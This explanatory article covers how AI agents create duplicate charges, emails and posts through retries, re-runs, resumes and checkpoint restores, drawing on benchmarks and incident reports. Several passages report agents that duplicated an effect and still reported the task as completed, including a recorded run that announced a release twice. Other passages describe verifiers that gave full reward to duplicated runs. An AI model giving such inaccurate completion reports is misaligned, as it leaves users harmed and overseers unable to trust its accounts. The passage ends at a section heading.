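# Duplicate effects when AI agents retry actions or re-run them to confirm them

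## What is a duplicate effect, and why does an agent repeat an action?

An AI agent is a language model that uses other software to take actions such as sending emails, charging cards, booking travel and editing databases. A duplicate effect occurs when an action takes effect more times than the task requires, for example when a customer pays twice or a colleague gets the same message again. The problem is older than language models. Any program that sends requests over a network can miss a reply, try again and place two orders when its owner wanted one. Agents can cause duplicates in this way too, and also in some ways that other programs don't.

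Suppose a firm tells its agent to charge a customer $120 and email a receipt. The agent has one tool that creates a charge at a payment service and another that sends email. It calls the charging tool with the customer's number and the amount, but the call times out because the payment service does not respond in the time allowed. If the agent calls the tool again, the customer will have paid $240 if the first charge went through, but if the agent gives up and the charge did not go through, the firm will not be paid.

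A tool call is a structured request in which the model names a tool and supplies its inputs, here a customer and an amount. The model only writes the call, and the harness, the software around the model, carries it out. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the harness as the system that processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls and returns results. The harness, or any software between it and the payment service, can therefore repeat a call that the model made once. An effect is a lasting change outside the agent, such as a charge, a sent email or a new database row. What the agent writes about its work is not an effect. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Detecting duplicates also requires counting the reservations, because a check that only looks for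 one would pass if the agent had booked two.

### Idempotence

Some actions do no harm when an agent repeats them. If the firm's database holds a status for each invoice, and the agent sets it to "paid" twice, the invoice is paid, just as it was after the first time. Such an operation is idempotent. Write *f* for the operation and *x* for the state before it; the operation is idempotent if

f(f(x)) = f(x) for every x.

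Setting the status to "paid" gives f(x) = "paid" whatever x was, so doing it again changes nothing. Adding $120 to the customer's bill gives f(x) = x + 120, so doing it twice gives f(f(x)) = x + 240. Overwriting a file, changing an address and cancelling a particular order are idempotent, while placing an order, opening a support ticket or sending an email creates another one each time. Small differences in wording can determine whether an action is idempotent. For example, "delete record 17" is idempotent, but "delete the newest record" removes a different record on every call.

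Repeating an idempotent operation produces the same state, but the reply may differ, as when a second attempt to create the same thing returns an error. AWS's *Idempotency and retries*, a manual from Amazon's cloud division, advises programmers to treat a duplicate-request error after a retry as success, since it usually means that the first attempt worked. However, repeating the operation is harmless only if nobody else has changed the same value in between. If an agent sets an invoice to "paid" and a clerk then changes it to "refunded", a late copy of the agent's request changes it back to "paid".

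An agent cannot always tell from a tool's name whether the tool is safe to retry. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, therefore lets a server label a tool as idempotent, which the charging tool in the example is not. Clients may treat a labeled tool as safe to retry after a failure, and should assume that an unlabeled one is not. But Model Context Protocol (2026) stresses that the label is a hint which a server can get wrong or misuse, and that many servers provide no labels at all.

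### What "once" can mean

Engineers distinguish three guarantees about how many times an action takes effect. At-most-once means that it takes effect once or not at all, at-least-once means that it takes effect one or more times, and exactly-once means that it takes effect a single time.

A client can get at-most-once behaviour by sending a request once and never retrying it, and at-least-once behaviour by repeating the request until it receives confirmation. AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* describes both as fairly simple and exactly-once as hard. If the request is a $120 charge, the customer pays $120 or nothing under at-most-once, and $120, $240 or more under at-least-once. Which failure is worse depends on the action. AWS recommends at-least-once for anything that is safe to re-run, and at-most-once for charging a card or sending a text message, because it considers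 a missing charge more tolerable than a double one.

It also matters what one is counting. Confluent's *Kafka Message Delivery Guarantees*, the manual of a widely used messaging system, defines the guarantees for the delivery of messages: exactly-once there means that each message arrives once and only once. Brooker (2014), in *Exactly-Once Delivery May Not Be What You Want*, argued that most builders need something else, namely that each message has its side effect once, however often it arrives. Brooker's illustration is a pizzeria whose workers sometimes walk off in the middle of an order, so that the owner hands the order to someone else and two pizzas reach the same house. The owner gives each order a number. The courier asks at the door whether a pizza with that number has already come, and if so takes the spare one away. Deliveries happen at least once, and the household still ends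 up with one pizza. (The order number plays the part of an idempotency key, an identifier by which a service can recognise a repeated request.)

### Requests, committed changes and results

The pizzeria example separates the trip to the door from the pizza on the table. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from faults, distinguishes three levels instead of two. A physical invocation is a request sent over the network. A committed mutation is a change that the remote service has carried out and durably stored. A semantic effect is the result that the task wanted. In the payment example, the invocation is the message to the payment service, the mutation is the entry in its ledger, and the effect is that this customer has paid $120 for this purchase.

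Each level can occur without the next. A request can vanish on the way and commit nothing. A charge can be committed and still miss the wanted result, for instance because it went to the wrong customer. The number of requests and the number of charges can differ too:

| What happens to the $120 charge | Requests reaching the service | Charges in the ledger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network drops the request; the agent gives up | 0 | 0 | The customer has not paid |
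| The network drops the reply; the agent gives up | 1 | 1 | The customer has paid once, and the agent does not know it |
| The network drops the reply; the agent retries | 2 | 2 | The customer has paid twice |
| The network drops the reply; the agent retries; the service recognises the repeat | 2 | 1 | The customer has paid once |
| The agent calls once; the network delivers the request twice | 2 | 2 | The customer has paid twice |

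Two requests often leave only one effect. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, examined AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated everyday apps. Abrich took the benchmark's own correct solutions to tasks from 16 templates and repeated the last write in each. The database's counters registered an additional change in 5 templates and none in the other 11. The counters record how many rows a call adds, updates or removes but do not compare the values in them, so the repeats in those 11 templates are probably harmless, though Abrich does not count this as proven. In UndoBench, a uniqueness rule in one database blocked a second copy of the same change. Counting repeated calls in an agent's log will therefore overstate the number of duplicate effects in some systems and understate it in others, where the repeat happened somewhere the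 log does not cover.

### Three routes to a duplicate

In the example, the timeout leads the agent to retry after an apparent failure. The charge went through, but the network dropped the reply (a lost acknowledgement). Because a timeout can occur whether or not the charge went through, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) conclude in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* that an agent should not retry blindly after an ambiguous failure. In their experiments, the largest gain from checking first was a drop in duplicate effects.

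Payment protocols written for agents can have the same problem. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) requires that one authorisation produce at most one economic effect, and reports that a draft protocol breaks this rule. Under the draft, the service adds a payment to the running total of money spent before it returns its response. If the response is lost and the client resends the request, the service can add the amount again unless it keeps a stable record of the request. This result comes from a symbolic model of the draft, not an attack on a running payment system, but the events occur in the same order as in the example.

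An agent can also repeat an action to confirm a success. Suppose the payment tool had returned "ok", and the firm had instructed the agent to verify its work before reporting. The agent could verify the charge with a read-back, a query that lists the customer's charges and changes nothing. Calling the charging tool again and seeing it succeed would also show that the tool works, but it would charge the customer another $120. The mistake is harder to spot when the action is part of something larger. If a script creates the charge and then prints a summary, running the script again to look at the summary creates a second charge. Nothing has failed in either case, so a rule about what to do after errors would not apply.

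In other cases the model makes one call and other software repeats it. AWS warns that a message queue may deliver a message twice even though the sender published it once. Some workflow systems save their progress and resume an interrupted job where it stopped. AWS's version reruns the interrupted step by default, which can repeat that step's effects. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026), a benchmark of six simulated services with injected faults, includes redelivery, in which the network delivers one request to the service twice and the agent sees an ordinary success.

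The repetition can begin before the agent starts. *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (2026) describes an incident on 1 May 2026 in which an outside system sent a message to start an agent service. The service accepted the message and began its run, but a proxy between them reported an error to the sender. Eight seconds later, the sender resent the identical message. Without protection, the second message could have started another complete run, repeating every action. The same day, the operators made the service store its response for 30 seconds and return it if the same sender sends an identical message.

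Better judgement by the model can prevent both retries and re-runs, because the model decides whether to make those calls. It makes no such decision when a request is redelivered. In that case, its record of the conversation correctly shows one charge and one confirmation, but doesn't show the duplicate charge.

### Why a duplicate is easy to miss

A test of the final state often passes a run that did the work twice. One AppWorld task asks the agent to send payment requests to coworkers who have not paid their share of a dinner, and the correct solution sends three. When Abrich repeated the final request, so that one coworker got two, the benchmark's tests still passed the run. They match each new request to an expected share by its receiver, so two requests to the same person count as one. The tests for a task about adding songs to a queue had the same gap. After Abrich added a check on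 the number of new records for each of the two task templates, the tests rejected all six runs with duplicates and passed all six correct runs.

Abrich planted these duplicates by hand, so they do not show how often agents produce them. But agents do repeat the call unprompted. In AppWorld's own baseline experiments, agents issued the same payment request twice in 29 failed runs. This gap in the tests affects training as well as grading, because three published training methods compute their rewards from the tests. A run with the duplicate would receive the same full reward as the correct run, so training would not discourage the duplicate.

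Checking only the agent's actions and reply can be just as misleading. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) show a run in which an agent performed a $15.50 checkout twice. The reply to the customer was correct, and the expected actions appeared in the right order. Only a check of the stored records failed, because the customer's loyalty balance was 310 points instead of 155. The check caught the duplicate because it included that balance. A state check catches a duplicate when it counts records or reads a value that the repeat has changed.

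The agent's own report usually doesn't reveal the duplicate either. In Li's experiments, agents that had duplicated an effect reported the task as completed 90% of the time. Sah and colleagues point out that a benchmark that checks only final answers may pass an agent that blindly repeats a committed action and fail one that safely halts.

An agent may also notice its mistake and repair it. Suppose it charges the customer twice, finds both charges and refunds one, so the balance is now correct. Li keeps two counts for every effect that a task requires. The first, *x*, is the number of times the effect was committed during the run, and the second, *ℓ*, is the number still standing at the end. The task succeeds if *ℓ* reaches the required number and the agent has damaged no unrelated record. It succeeds exactly once only if *x* also never exceeds that number. For the repaired charge, the required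 number is 1, *ℓ* is 1 and *x* is 2, so the run contains a duplicate effect, because in Li's words "a refunded double charge was still charged". The customer may have been short of $120 until the refund arrived, and the refund is one more action whose reply can go missing. If the agent also emailed a receipt after each charge, the refund does not remove the second email from the customer's inbox.

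## Why can an agent not tell whether its first attempt worked?

The timeout in the payment example comes from the agent's side of the connection. The harness, or a library it uses, starts a timer when it sends the $120 charge and returns an error when the time runs out, whatever the payment service is doing. *Status Codes*, part of the manual for gRPC, a system that programs use to call one another, warns that a missed-deadline error may appear even when an operation that changes something has succeeded.

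Longer timeouts make false timeouts rarer but do not eliminate them, and waiting ties up memory and connections. According to Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, Amazon's engineers decide what share of false timeouts they can accept, for example 0.1%, and set the limit at the response time that 99.9% of requests stay within. With that setting, an agent that makes 10,000 calls to a healthy service will see about ten time out.

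### What may lie behind the response

Li distinguishes five hidden outcomes of a request. Four of them can lie behind a timeout, and the fifth looks like a success.

| Hidden outcome | What happened | What the agent sees | What sending the same request again does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never executed | The request got lost, or the service failed before acting on it | Timeout | Completes the task |
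| Lost acknowledgement | The service acted, but its reply never arrived | Timeout | Creates a duplicate |
| Late commit | The request is still in flight and will take effect later | Timeout | Creates a duplicate once the original takes effect |
| Partly executed | The service carried out some of a batch and then stopped | Timeout | Duplicates the part already done |
| Redelivery | The network delivered the request twice | Success | Adds a third effect, though the agent has no reason to repeat the call |

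A request can still commit after the client stops waiting, because this does not cancel the request. It may still be in a queue, and the service will carry it out later.

A request can be partially executed only if it has several parts. In one of Li's tasks, the agent records four database changes with a single call that inserts four rows, one after another. If the service stops halfway and the call times out, the table holds two rows. If the agent then resends the whole batch, the table will hold six rows, and if it gives up, two rows will still be missing. The agent has to query the table and send only the missing rows.

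If the connection breaks midway through an exchange, the client cannot tell whether the operation succeeded. Other failures are clear. Leach, in *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, an article from the payment company Stripe, gives the example of a client that cannot connect to the server at all. The request never left, so the client can safely send it again.

A server's error code does not always show whether a request took effect. Li's simulated services return the same general server error (HTTP 500) in some runs where the request took effect and in some where it did not. In the same benchmark, a "service unavailable" error always means that nothing happened, but real services may not guarantee this. gRPC's documentation describes its own "unavailable" error as probably temporary and suggests retrying, but warns that it is not always safe to retry operations that are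 not idempotent.

Email had this problem long before agents did. In *Duplicate messages and SMTP*, Partridge (1988) traced many repeated emails to the last step of a delivery between two mail servers. The sending server marks the end of the message with a line containing a single dot, and the receiving server replies with a confirmation. Many receiving servers did other work before replying, such as looking up every address on a mailing list, which could take several minutes. Some sending servers waited only a minute or two before sending the message again. Partridge suspected that this was the second most common cause of duplicate messages on the Internet. The paper advised receiving servers to confirm as soon as the message was safely on disk, and sending servers to wait at least five minutes for the confirmation. This makes duplicates less likely, but the connection can still fail before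 the confirmation arrives, leaving the sending server unsure whether the message was accepted. If it resends, a customer could get two copies of a receipt that an agent sent only once.

After a redelivery, the agent has no doubt about whether the charge worked. If it listed the customer's charges anyway, it would find two, but too late to do anything except refund the duplicate.

### The Two Generals' Problem

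Computer scientists have known since the 1970s that no exchange of messages can remove every form of doubt about whether a first attempt worked. E. A. Akkoyunlu, K. Ekanadham and R. V. Huber published the argument in 1975, using two groups of gangsters as the example. Jim Gray retold it in 1978 with two generals, and it has been called the Two Generals' Problem since.

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) analyses a version of the coordinated attack problem in which two divisions of an army camp on hills on either side of an enemy-held valley. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals can communicate only by a messenger, who may get lost or captured. General A sends "Let's attack at dawn." A will not attack without knowing that the message arrived, so General B sends a confirmation. B knows that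 A is waiting for it, so B will not attack without knowing that the confirmation arrived. A then has to confirm the confirmation. The exchange never ends, even if the messenger gets through every time.

The proof that no cleverer scheme works is short:

1. Suppose that some number of delivered messages is enough to guarantee a joint attack, and take the smallest such number.
2. It cannot be zero, because then B would never hear of the plan. So there is a last message.
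3. The general who sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived.
4. Under a correct scheme neither general ever attacks alone, so the other general must attack too, even if the last message never arrives.
5. The last message was therefore unnecessary, and a smaller number would have been enough. This contradicts step 1.

According to Halpern and Moses, the generals lack common knowledge, which would require that both know of the attack, both know that both know, and so on through every level. Each delivered message adds at most one level. Halpern and Moses prove that a guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge, and that messages that might not arrive cannot create it.

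A payment requires less than the joint attack in the generals' paradox, although Dahlin's lecture notes for a University of Texas course on computer systems list exactly-once behaviour among the goals that lead to the paradox. The agent and the payment service do not have to act at the same moment, and the agent only needs to know that the charge exists. A single reply is enough for that, if it arrives. The service may never receive confirmation that its reply arrived, but this does no harm.

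If no reply arrives, the agent can send the request again until one does, provided that the service can recognise the repeat and answer it without charging again. So the Two Generals' Problem rules out certainty that both sides share, but it does not rule out a single charge that the agent eventually learns about. (If the network never delivers another message, no scheme will help.)

### When two situations look the same

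Many services cannot recognise a repeat. The agent then has to decide from what it can observe, and Li gives a definition of when observation is not enough. Let *r* be the request, *o* the response to it, and *s* and *s′* two hidden outcomes. The outcomes are observation-equivalent for *o* if

P(o | s) = P(o | s′)

and every read that the agent makes before the effect of *r* becomes visible returns the same result under both. In words, the response is equally likely either way, and looking does not help yet.

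How long an effect stays hidden from the agent depends on what happened to the request and on the service. If only the acknowledgement was lost, the charge is already in the ledger, and an up-to-date list shows it at once. Some lists lag by a time that Li calls *λ*, so a read at time *t* shows only effects committed before *t* − *λ*. In Li's simulated mail service, a sent message can take two minutes to appear in the Sent folder, and until then a successful email looks like one that the service never sent. If the request commits late, the effect stays hidden for longer, because the lag begins only when the request takes effect.

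In Li's tests, an agent could not tell whether the service had carried out a timed-out request, because the two responses were byte-for-byte identical and the simulated clock advanced equally in both cases. Li compared pairs of simulated worlds that differed only in whether the request had been carried out. The agent's first action after the timeout was the same in 87% of 136 pairs. When Li ran the same world twice, the first actions matched in 82% of 272 pairs, since a model does not always make the same choice. If agents had detected the hidden outcome, the first figure should have been lower than the second, though samples of this size could miss a slight difference. The test mainly checks that the benchmark does not leak the answer. A stronger model would be no better at telling whether the request had worked, but it could make a better choice about what to do next.

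### Why an empty read-back does not settle it

The natural next step is to list the customer's charges and to retry only if the $120 is missing. But an empty list is ambiguous too. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, a test of how models decide after a timeout, give three situations that fit a "not found" result:

- the first attempt has ended without any effect;
- it is still running and will take effect later;
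- it has taken effect, but the list has not caught up.

A retry that the service cannot identify as a repeat creates a duplicate in the second and third situations, while giving up leaves the task undone in the first. The benchmark weights the three situations equally for scoring, but these weights are not an estimate of how common each one is.

Li proves that no strategy based on reading back can avoid this dilemma in general. The result, Proposition 1, concerns a write that is not idempotent, accepts no idempotency key and times out at time *t*₀. It compares two worlds. In the first, the request never executes. In the second, it executes *δ* seconds after the timeout. Take any policy, meaning any rule for choosing actions, that depends only on what the agent observes. If the policy is certain to complete the task within *T* seconds of the timeout in the first world, then it is certain to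 create a duplicate in the second world whenever

δ > T + λ.

The proof compares what the agent sees in the two worlds:

1. In the first world, the original request never takes effect, so the agent can complete the task only by sending it again. It does so at most *T* seconds after the timeout.
2. In the second world, the original has not taken effect by then, so every read returns what it returned in the first world.
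3. The policy depends only on observations, and these are the same. The agent therefore sends the request again in the second world as well.
4. The original then takes effect in addition to the retry.

Li's condition is stricter than the argument requires. An agent can also create a duplicate after the first attempt has taken effect, if the list does not show the result yet. This lag prolongs the time in which the agent cannot tell a successful attempt from a failed one.

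Suppose the payment service accepts no keys, its list of charges is always up to date (*λ* = 0), and the agent's call times out after 30 seconds:

| Time | What the agent does and sees | Charges if the request was lost | Charges if the request is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Sends the $120 charge | 0 | 0 |
| 30 s | The call times out | 0 | 0 |
| 35 s | Lists the customer's charges and finds none | 0 | 0 |
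| 40 s | Sends the charge again, which commits and returns "ok" | 1 | 1 |
| 90 s | Nothing, because it has moved on | 1 | 2 |

Here *T* is 10 seconds and *δ* is 60 seconds. The agent observes the same thing in both worlds, but the customer pays $120 in one and $240 in the other. If the agent had checked at 95 seconds, it would have found the original charge. But that check would have been too early for a request that took effect after 200 seconds, and any fixed wait would fail if the delay were long enough.

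Retrying less often prevents some duplicate payments but leaves more lost payments unmade. If an agent retries half the time when it can't tell whether a payment worked, it will leave half of the lost payments unmade and duplicate half of those that were late enough to look lost.

In one of Li's recorded runs, for example, the model Claude Opus 5.5 had to announce a software release on a simulated LinkedIn, and its call to publish the post timed out. It listed the recent posts, published again and listed them once more. It then opened a ticket, sent the summary email and reported the task as completed. The first post did not exist yet when the agent looked for it. It went live 90 seconds after the agent had sent it, so the release was announced twice.

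### What would settle it

Proposition 1 depends on the delay having no known limit. If the service guarantees that a request takes effect within *Δ* seconds of the timeout or not at all, the agent can wait until *t*₀ + *Δ* + *λ* and then read. An empty result then means the original request will never take effect, so the agent can send it again.

With a bound of 60 seconds, the agent in the timeline would check 90 seconds after sending the charge. For an email with the same bound and a Sent folder that lags by two minutes, it would have to wait three minutes after the timeout. It has to wait like this after every ambiguous write, even when the original worked at once. Finding out what *Δ* is poses a larger difficulty. Li notes that few services document such a bound, and none of the tools in the benchmark does. An agent that guesses may still create a duplicate if the delay is longer than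 its guess.

A service can also help by reporting the status of the operation itself instead of only listing finished charges. Liu and colleagues' simulator includes a lookup that does this. The lookup distinguishes a pending attempt from a failed one, and it returns "not executed" only if the attempt has ended and can no longer take effect. It therefore returns different results for a lost request and a late one, so the two are no longer observation-equivalent.

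The simulator is built to provide this guarantee. A real service can report only on requests that have reached it, so a request still delayed in the network would look as if it had never been sent. An idempotency key covers that case too, because the service can match the original to the retry whichever arrives first.

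## Which parts of an agent system repeat an action?

The model is only one of several parts of an agent system that can send a charge again. Software below the model often retries before the model has read any error, and software above it can restart a step or the whole task. From the network upwards, the layers are:

| Layer | Who decides to repeat | What the decision rests on | Does the model learn of it? |
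|---|---|---|---|
| Network or message queue | The transport software | Whether a message seems to have got through | No |
| Client library | Retry rules that a programmer set or left at their defaults | The error from one request | Only if every attempt fails, and then it gets a single error |
| Harness | Retry rules for tool calls or steps | The error from one call or step | Only if every attempt fails |
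| Model | The model | The conversation so far | Yes, while the first call is still in its history |
| Workflow system | Rules for resuming after a pause or crash | The last saved state | Usually not |
| User or scheduler | A person, a timer or an outside program | Whether the first run reported back | No, because the new run starts with its own history |

### Retries below the model

A tool usually reaches a service through a client library, ready-made code that sends requests and handles errors. According to AWS's *Retry behavior*, Amazon's libraries make up to three attempts by default. They retry after timeouts and most general server errors, even though the service may already have carried out the action in either case. The program that called the library receives a success or the final error.

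Suppose the payment tool uses a library with these rules, and the first reply gets lost. The library times out, waits at most 50 milliseconds and sends the charge again, and this time the reply arrives. The customer has paid $240, but the harness and the model each receive one successful result. Telling the model to check before retrying would not help, because it has no failure to react to. Amazon's libraries have a budget that blocks retries when many requests fail, but its purpose is to protect overloaded services. It starts at 500 tokens and a retry after a timeout uses 14, so a single charge will not exhaust it.

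The harness may have its own retry rules. LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, offers a component that repeats failed tool calls. By default, the component retries a call up to twice, after waits of about one and two seconds. The model receives an error message only if all three attempts fail, and it may then call the tool again.

LangGraph, LangChain's framework for running an agent as a series of steps, can retry a whole step. According to LangChain's *Fault tolerance*, a step with a retry policy gets three attempts by default, and a timeout triggers a retry. LangGraph clears what the timed-out attempt wrote to the agent's saved state, but it can't undo a charge at a payment service. If one step both charges the customer and emails the receipt, a timeout on the email will cause a second charge, even if the payment service had already confirmed the first.

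LangGraph gives a step's code the attempt number, so a programmer could have the code list the customer's charges on every attempt after the first. LangChain's example uses the number to switch to a fallback service. For a payment, switching could be worse than a plain retry, because the second payment provider would have no record of the first one's charge.

An engineer who builds agents at Amazon Advertising writes in Foojay's *Your Agent's Tool Calls Will Run Twice* (2026) of having lost more time to repeated tool calls than to any other failure. Typically, the runtime repeats a step that was slow but had succeeded, and somebody then has to find the duplicate and undo it by hand.

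### Eighteen requests for one charge

Retries at different layers multiply. Suppose the library makes three attempts, the harness makes three, and the model calls the tool a second time after reading the error. Each harness attempt starts a new series of library attempts, and each call by the model starts a new series of harness attempts:

3 × 3 × 2 = 18 requests.

If the service carries out all 18 requests but no reply arrives in time, the customer pays $2,160 for a $120 purchase, and the model's history shows two failed calls.

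This is an upper limit, reached only if the fault outlasts every attempt. A single lost reply produces two charges, because the library's second attempt succeeds and no error reaches the other layers. If the fault persists and the server returns errors immediately, the default waits in Amazon's libraries and LangChain's component allow the first nine requests to go out in less than five seconds, before any error reaches the model.

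Amazon Builders' Library describes a similar case in which five layers of services each try a request three times, multiplying the load on the database at the bottom by 243. The example is about overload, but the same arithmetic gives an upper limit on duplicates. For most operations that use few resources, it recommends retrying at only one point in the stack. In the payment example, limiting the client library to a single attempt reduces 18 requests to 6, and also turning off the harness's retries leaves only the 2 requests from the model's own calls.

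### A second call by the model

When one agent passes an action to another, the first can repeat it after being wrongly told that it failed. *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* describes a case from 30 April 2026 involving an agent that exchanged 200 USDT, a digital currency tied to the dollar, for bitcoin each day. It sent the order to a second agent that controlled the wallet. The wallet agent reported "failed", so the first agent tried again. Both exchanges went through, three minutes apart, and the owner spent 400 USDT instead of 200.

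The operators had already fixed a related fault in the wallet agent after a near miss. That fix did not cover the agent above it, which still accepted the first "failed" without checking it. After the incident, they added a rule that this agent must confirm the first transaction is not on the public ledger before it tries again.

### Resuming after a pause or a crash

Firms often want a person to approve an agent's riskier actions, so the workflow has to save its state, wait, and continue when the answer arrives. In LangGraph, the step that asked for approval then restarts from its beginning, not from the line where it paused. As LangChain's *Interrupts* explains, everything in the step before the pause therefore runs a second time.

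Suppose one step charges the customer and then asks a manager to approve the wording of the receipt. When the manager approves, the step restarts and charges the customer again, even though nothing failed and the manager approved only the wording. The saved state will look normal because it shows only the second charge. The first run of the step never finished, so its result was never saved.

Loops make this worse. Imagine a step that emails the manager a question, pauses for the answer and asks again if the answer is invalid. If the manager gives two invalid answers and then a valid one, three emails would have been enough. But every answer restarts the step and replays all the earlier rounds:

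| Event | Emails sent | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The step starts | 1 | 1 |
| First invalid answer | 2 | 3 |
| Second invalid answer | 3 | 6 |
| Valid answer | 3 | 9 |

LangChain warns against such loops and advises programmers to put effects after the pause, move them into a separate step or make them idempotent. In the receipt example, LangGraph would finish a separate charging step and save its result before starting the approval step. In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a post on LangChain's forum, a developer complained that splitting steps "feels like ceremony forced by the runtime" and asked whether code can detect that it is running after a pause. LangGraph has an internal flag for this, but it also turns on during ordinary retries.

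Recovering from a crash can also repeat an effect. LangChain's *Durable execution* describes how programmers can wrap an operation as a "task", whose result LangGraph saves. On resuming, LangGraph reads the results of finished tasks from storage and runs unfinished ones again. If the crash comes after a charge goes through but before the task's result is saved, LangGraph can make the charge again. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a worker process that dies after the outside service has committed a change but before the worker has recorded it, so the task looks unfinished to the process that takes over.

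How much work a system repeats after a crash also depends on how often it saves its progress. LangGraph's fastest mode saves only when a run ends or pauses, so a crash loses the record of everything since the last save. A middle mode saves while the next step is running, with a small risk that a crash comes before the save finishes. The safest mode saves before the next step starts, but a crash can still come after a charge and before the save that records it.

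LangGraph is not unusual in having such problems. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, surveyed 12 agent frameworks and coding assistants and listed at least 45 reported issues with the side effects of tool calls. None of the 12 enforces exactly-once behaviour for tool calls. For ten of them, the main finding was some kind of repetition:

- In LangGraph, tools run again when a workflow resumes.
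- In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a tool runs again after the user approves it.
- In CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents, the whole team runs twice and resends emails.
- In n8n, a tool for automating office tasks, retries repeat charges.

These are user reports and warnings, and some are stronger evidence than others. One is about duplicate requests to the model, which cost money but may have no effect outside the agent. The survey shows that the problem is widespread among frameworks, but it doesn't measure how often a given agent repeats an action.

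### How an agent loses track of what it did

A record of an earlier charge in the model's context gives it a reason to be careful about charging again. But that record can drop out of the context, and a second charge then looks like the obvious next step.

A model can repeat an action during a long job. It can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness may replace older messages with a summary. If the summary omits a charge the model has already made, the model's context contains the instruction to charge the customer but no sign that this has been done. Jarmak points out that once a system overwrites its notes, later rewrites can't recover what earlier ones dropped. Jarmak's design keeps the full record unchanged and builds the shorter notes from it.

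Handing a job from one agent to another can also duplicate an action. Suppose a coordinating program hasn't heard from agent A for a while and gives its job to agent B. If A charged the customer without recording it, B will find the job open and charge again. A may also be slow rather than stopped. Jarmak gives an example in which the first worker isn't told that it has lost the job, so it carries on. The remedy in that example is a number that goes up with each reassignment. The target system rejects any request that carries an old number. This blocks A's late requests, but it doesn't stop B from repeating a charge that A made before the hand-over.

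Agent frameworks let people restore a checkpoint, a saved copy of the agent's state, after an error or to try a different approach. Restoring it erases the agent's record of everything it did after the checkpoint was saved. Any payment the agent made in that time remains in the payment service's ledger, but the agent has no record of it and may make it again.

Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code, running on the model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank that could detect duplicate transfers by their reference numbers. The checkpoint came just before the transfer. The bank made a duplicate transfer in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 trials without one. The model wrote the reference number itself and wrote a new one after the restore, so the bank treated the second transfer as a separate payment. According to Zheng and colleagues, rounding in the graphics processors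 may lead a model to word a request differently on a second run, even at the setting meant to remove randomness.

The experiment used only ten trials, one model and one simulated bank. Even if the true duplication rate were 80%, all ten trials would produce duplicates about one time in nine. The experiment shows how the failure works, but it is weak evidence for the paper's claim that agents "inevitably" produce different calls after a restore. The result also depends on the agent choosing the reference. If the harness had chosen it and saved it in the checkpoint, the agent could have sent the same reference again.

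Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible calls outside the checkpoint. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new call with the log, ignoring details such as reference numbers and times. If the call matched an earlier one, the agent would get the recorded response and the new call would not be sent to the bank. They did not build or evaluate this, and they note that the second model could misjudge a call.

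### When the whole task arrives twice

A person whose screen hangs may submit a task again, and a scheduler may restart a job that has not reported back. The second run starts without the first run's history, no matter how carefully the agent kept it.

On 1 May 2026, an outside system sent a webhook, a notice that one service sends to another when something happens, and resent it eight seconds later. The first webhook had already started an agent run to rebalance a portfolio, so the second risked starting another. According to *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions*, the resent webhook might instead have received an error because the first run was still going, and the sender would then have lost track of that run.

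The operators' fix stores each response for 30 seconds and recognises a copy by a fingerprint computed from the sender's identity and the exact bytes of the message. A copy that arrives after the 30 seconds starts a new run, as does a message with the same content in a slightly different format. If a sender deliberately sends an identical message within the 30 seconds to repeat an action, the action is still done only once.

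This check and the rule that the operators adopted after the double exchange cover different layers. Looking for the first transaction before retrying does not stop a duplicate message that reaches the service before the agent starts. An agent can also decide mid-run to make the same exchange again, which recognising duplicate messages does not prevent.

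## When does checking an action perform it again?

An agent that repeats a charge to check that the first one went through may charge the customer twice without learning whether the first one worked. If the first call returned "ok" by mistake, the second call makes the only charge and returns "ok". If the first call did charge the customer, the second call charges them again and also returns "ok". Repeating the call shows whether the first attempt worked only if the service responds differently to a duplicate, for example by refusing it.

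An agent may run a script again only to see its output. Harnesses commonly cut off long output, so an agent that has deployed a new version of a website may see only part of the log and repeat the deployment to read the rest. Reinstalling the same version changes nothing, but if the script also emails the release notes, subscribers get a second copy. If the agent had saved the output to a file during the first run, it could have read the file instead.

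In a browser, the agent may press the submit button again or reload the page that appeared after it sent a form. thoughtbot's *HTTP Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident* explains that clicking a link gets information from a server, while submitting a form can run a program or send an email. Reloading the resulting page makes the browser send the form again, usually after a warning. A website can avoid this by redirecting the browser to a separate confirmation page, so a reload fetches only that page.

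Tests can have real effects too. An agent that wants to know whether its receipts go out may send the customer another one marked "test". Sending it to the agent's own address would spare the customer but show only that email works in general. An end-to-end test imitates a whole purchase, from filling the basket to paying, so every run on a live system can create an order, a charge and a receipt.

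There is usually a record that the agent can read instead:

| Question | Check that acts again | Record to read |
|---|---|---|
| Did the deployment work? | Running the script again | The saved log, or the version the server reports |
| Did the form go through? | Submitting it again or reloading | The list of orders |
| Did the receipt go out? | Sending the customer a "test" receipt | The mail service's log of sent messages |
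| Does the checkout work? | Making a test purchase on the live site | The latest real orders |

### Safe and idempotent requests

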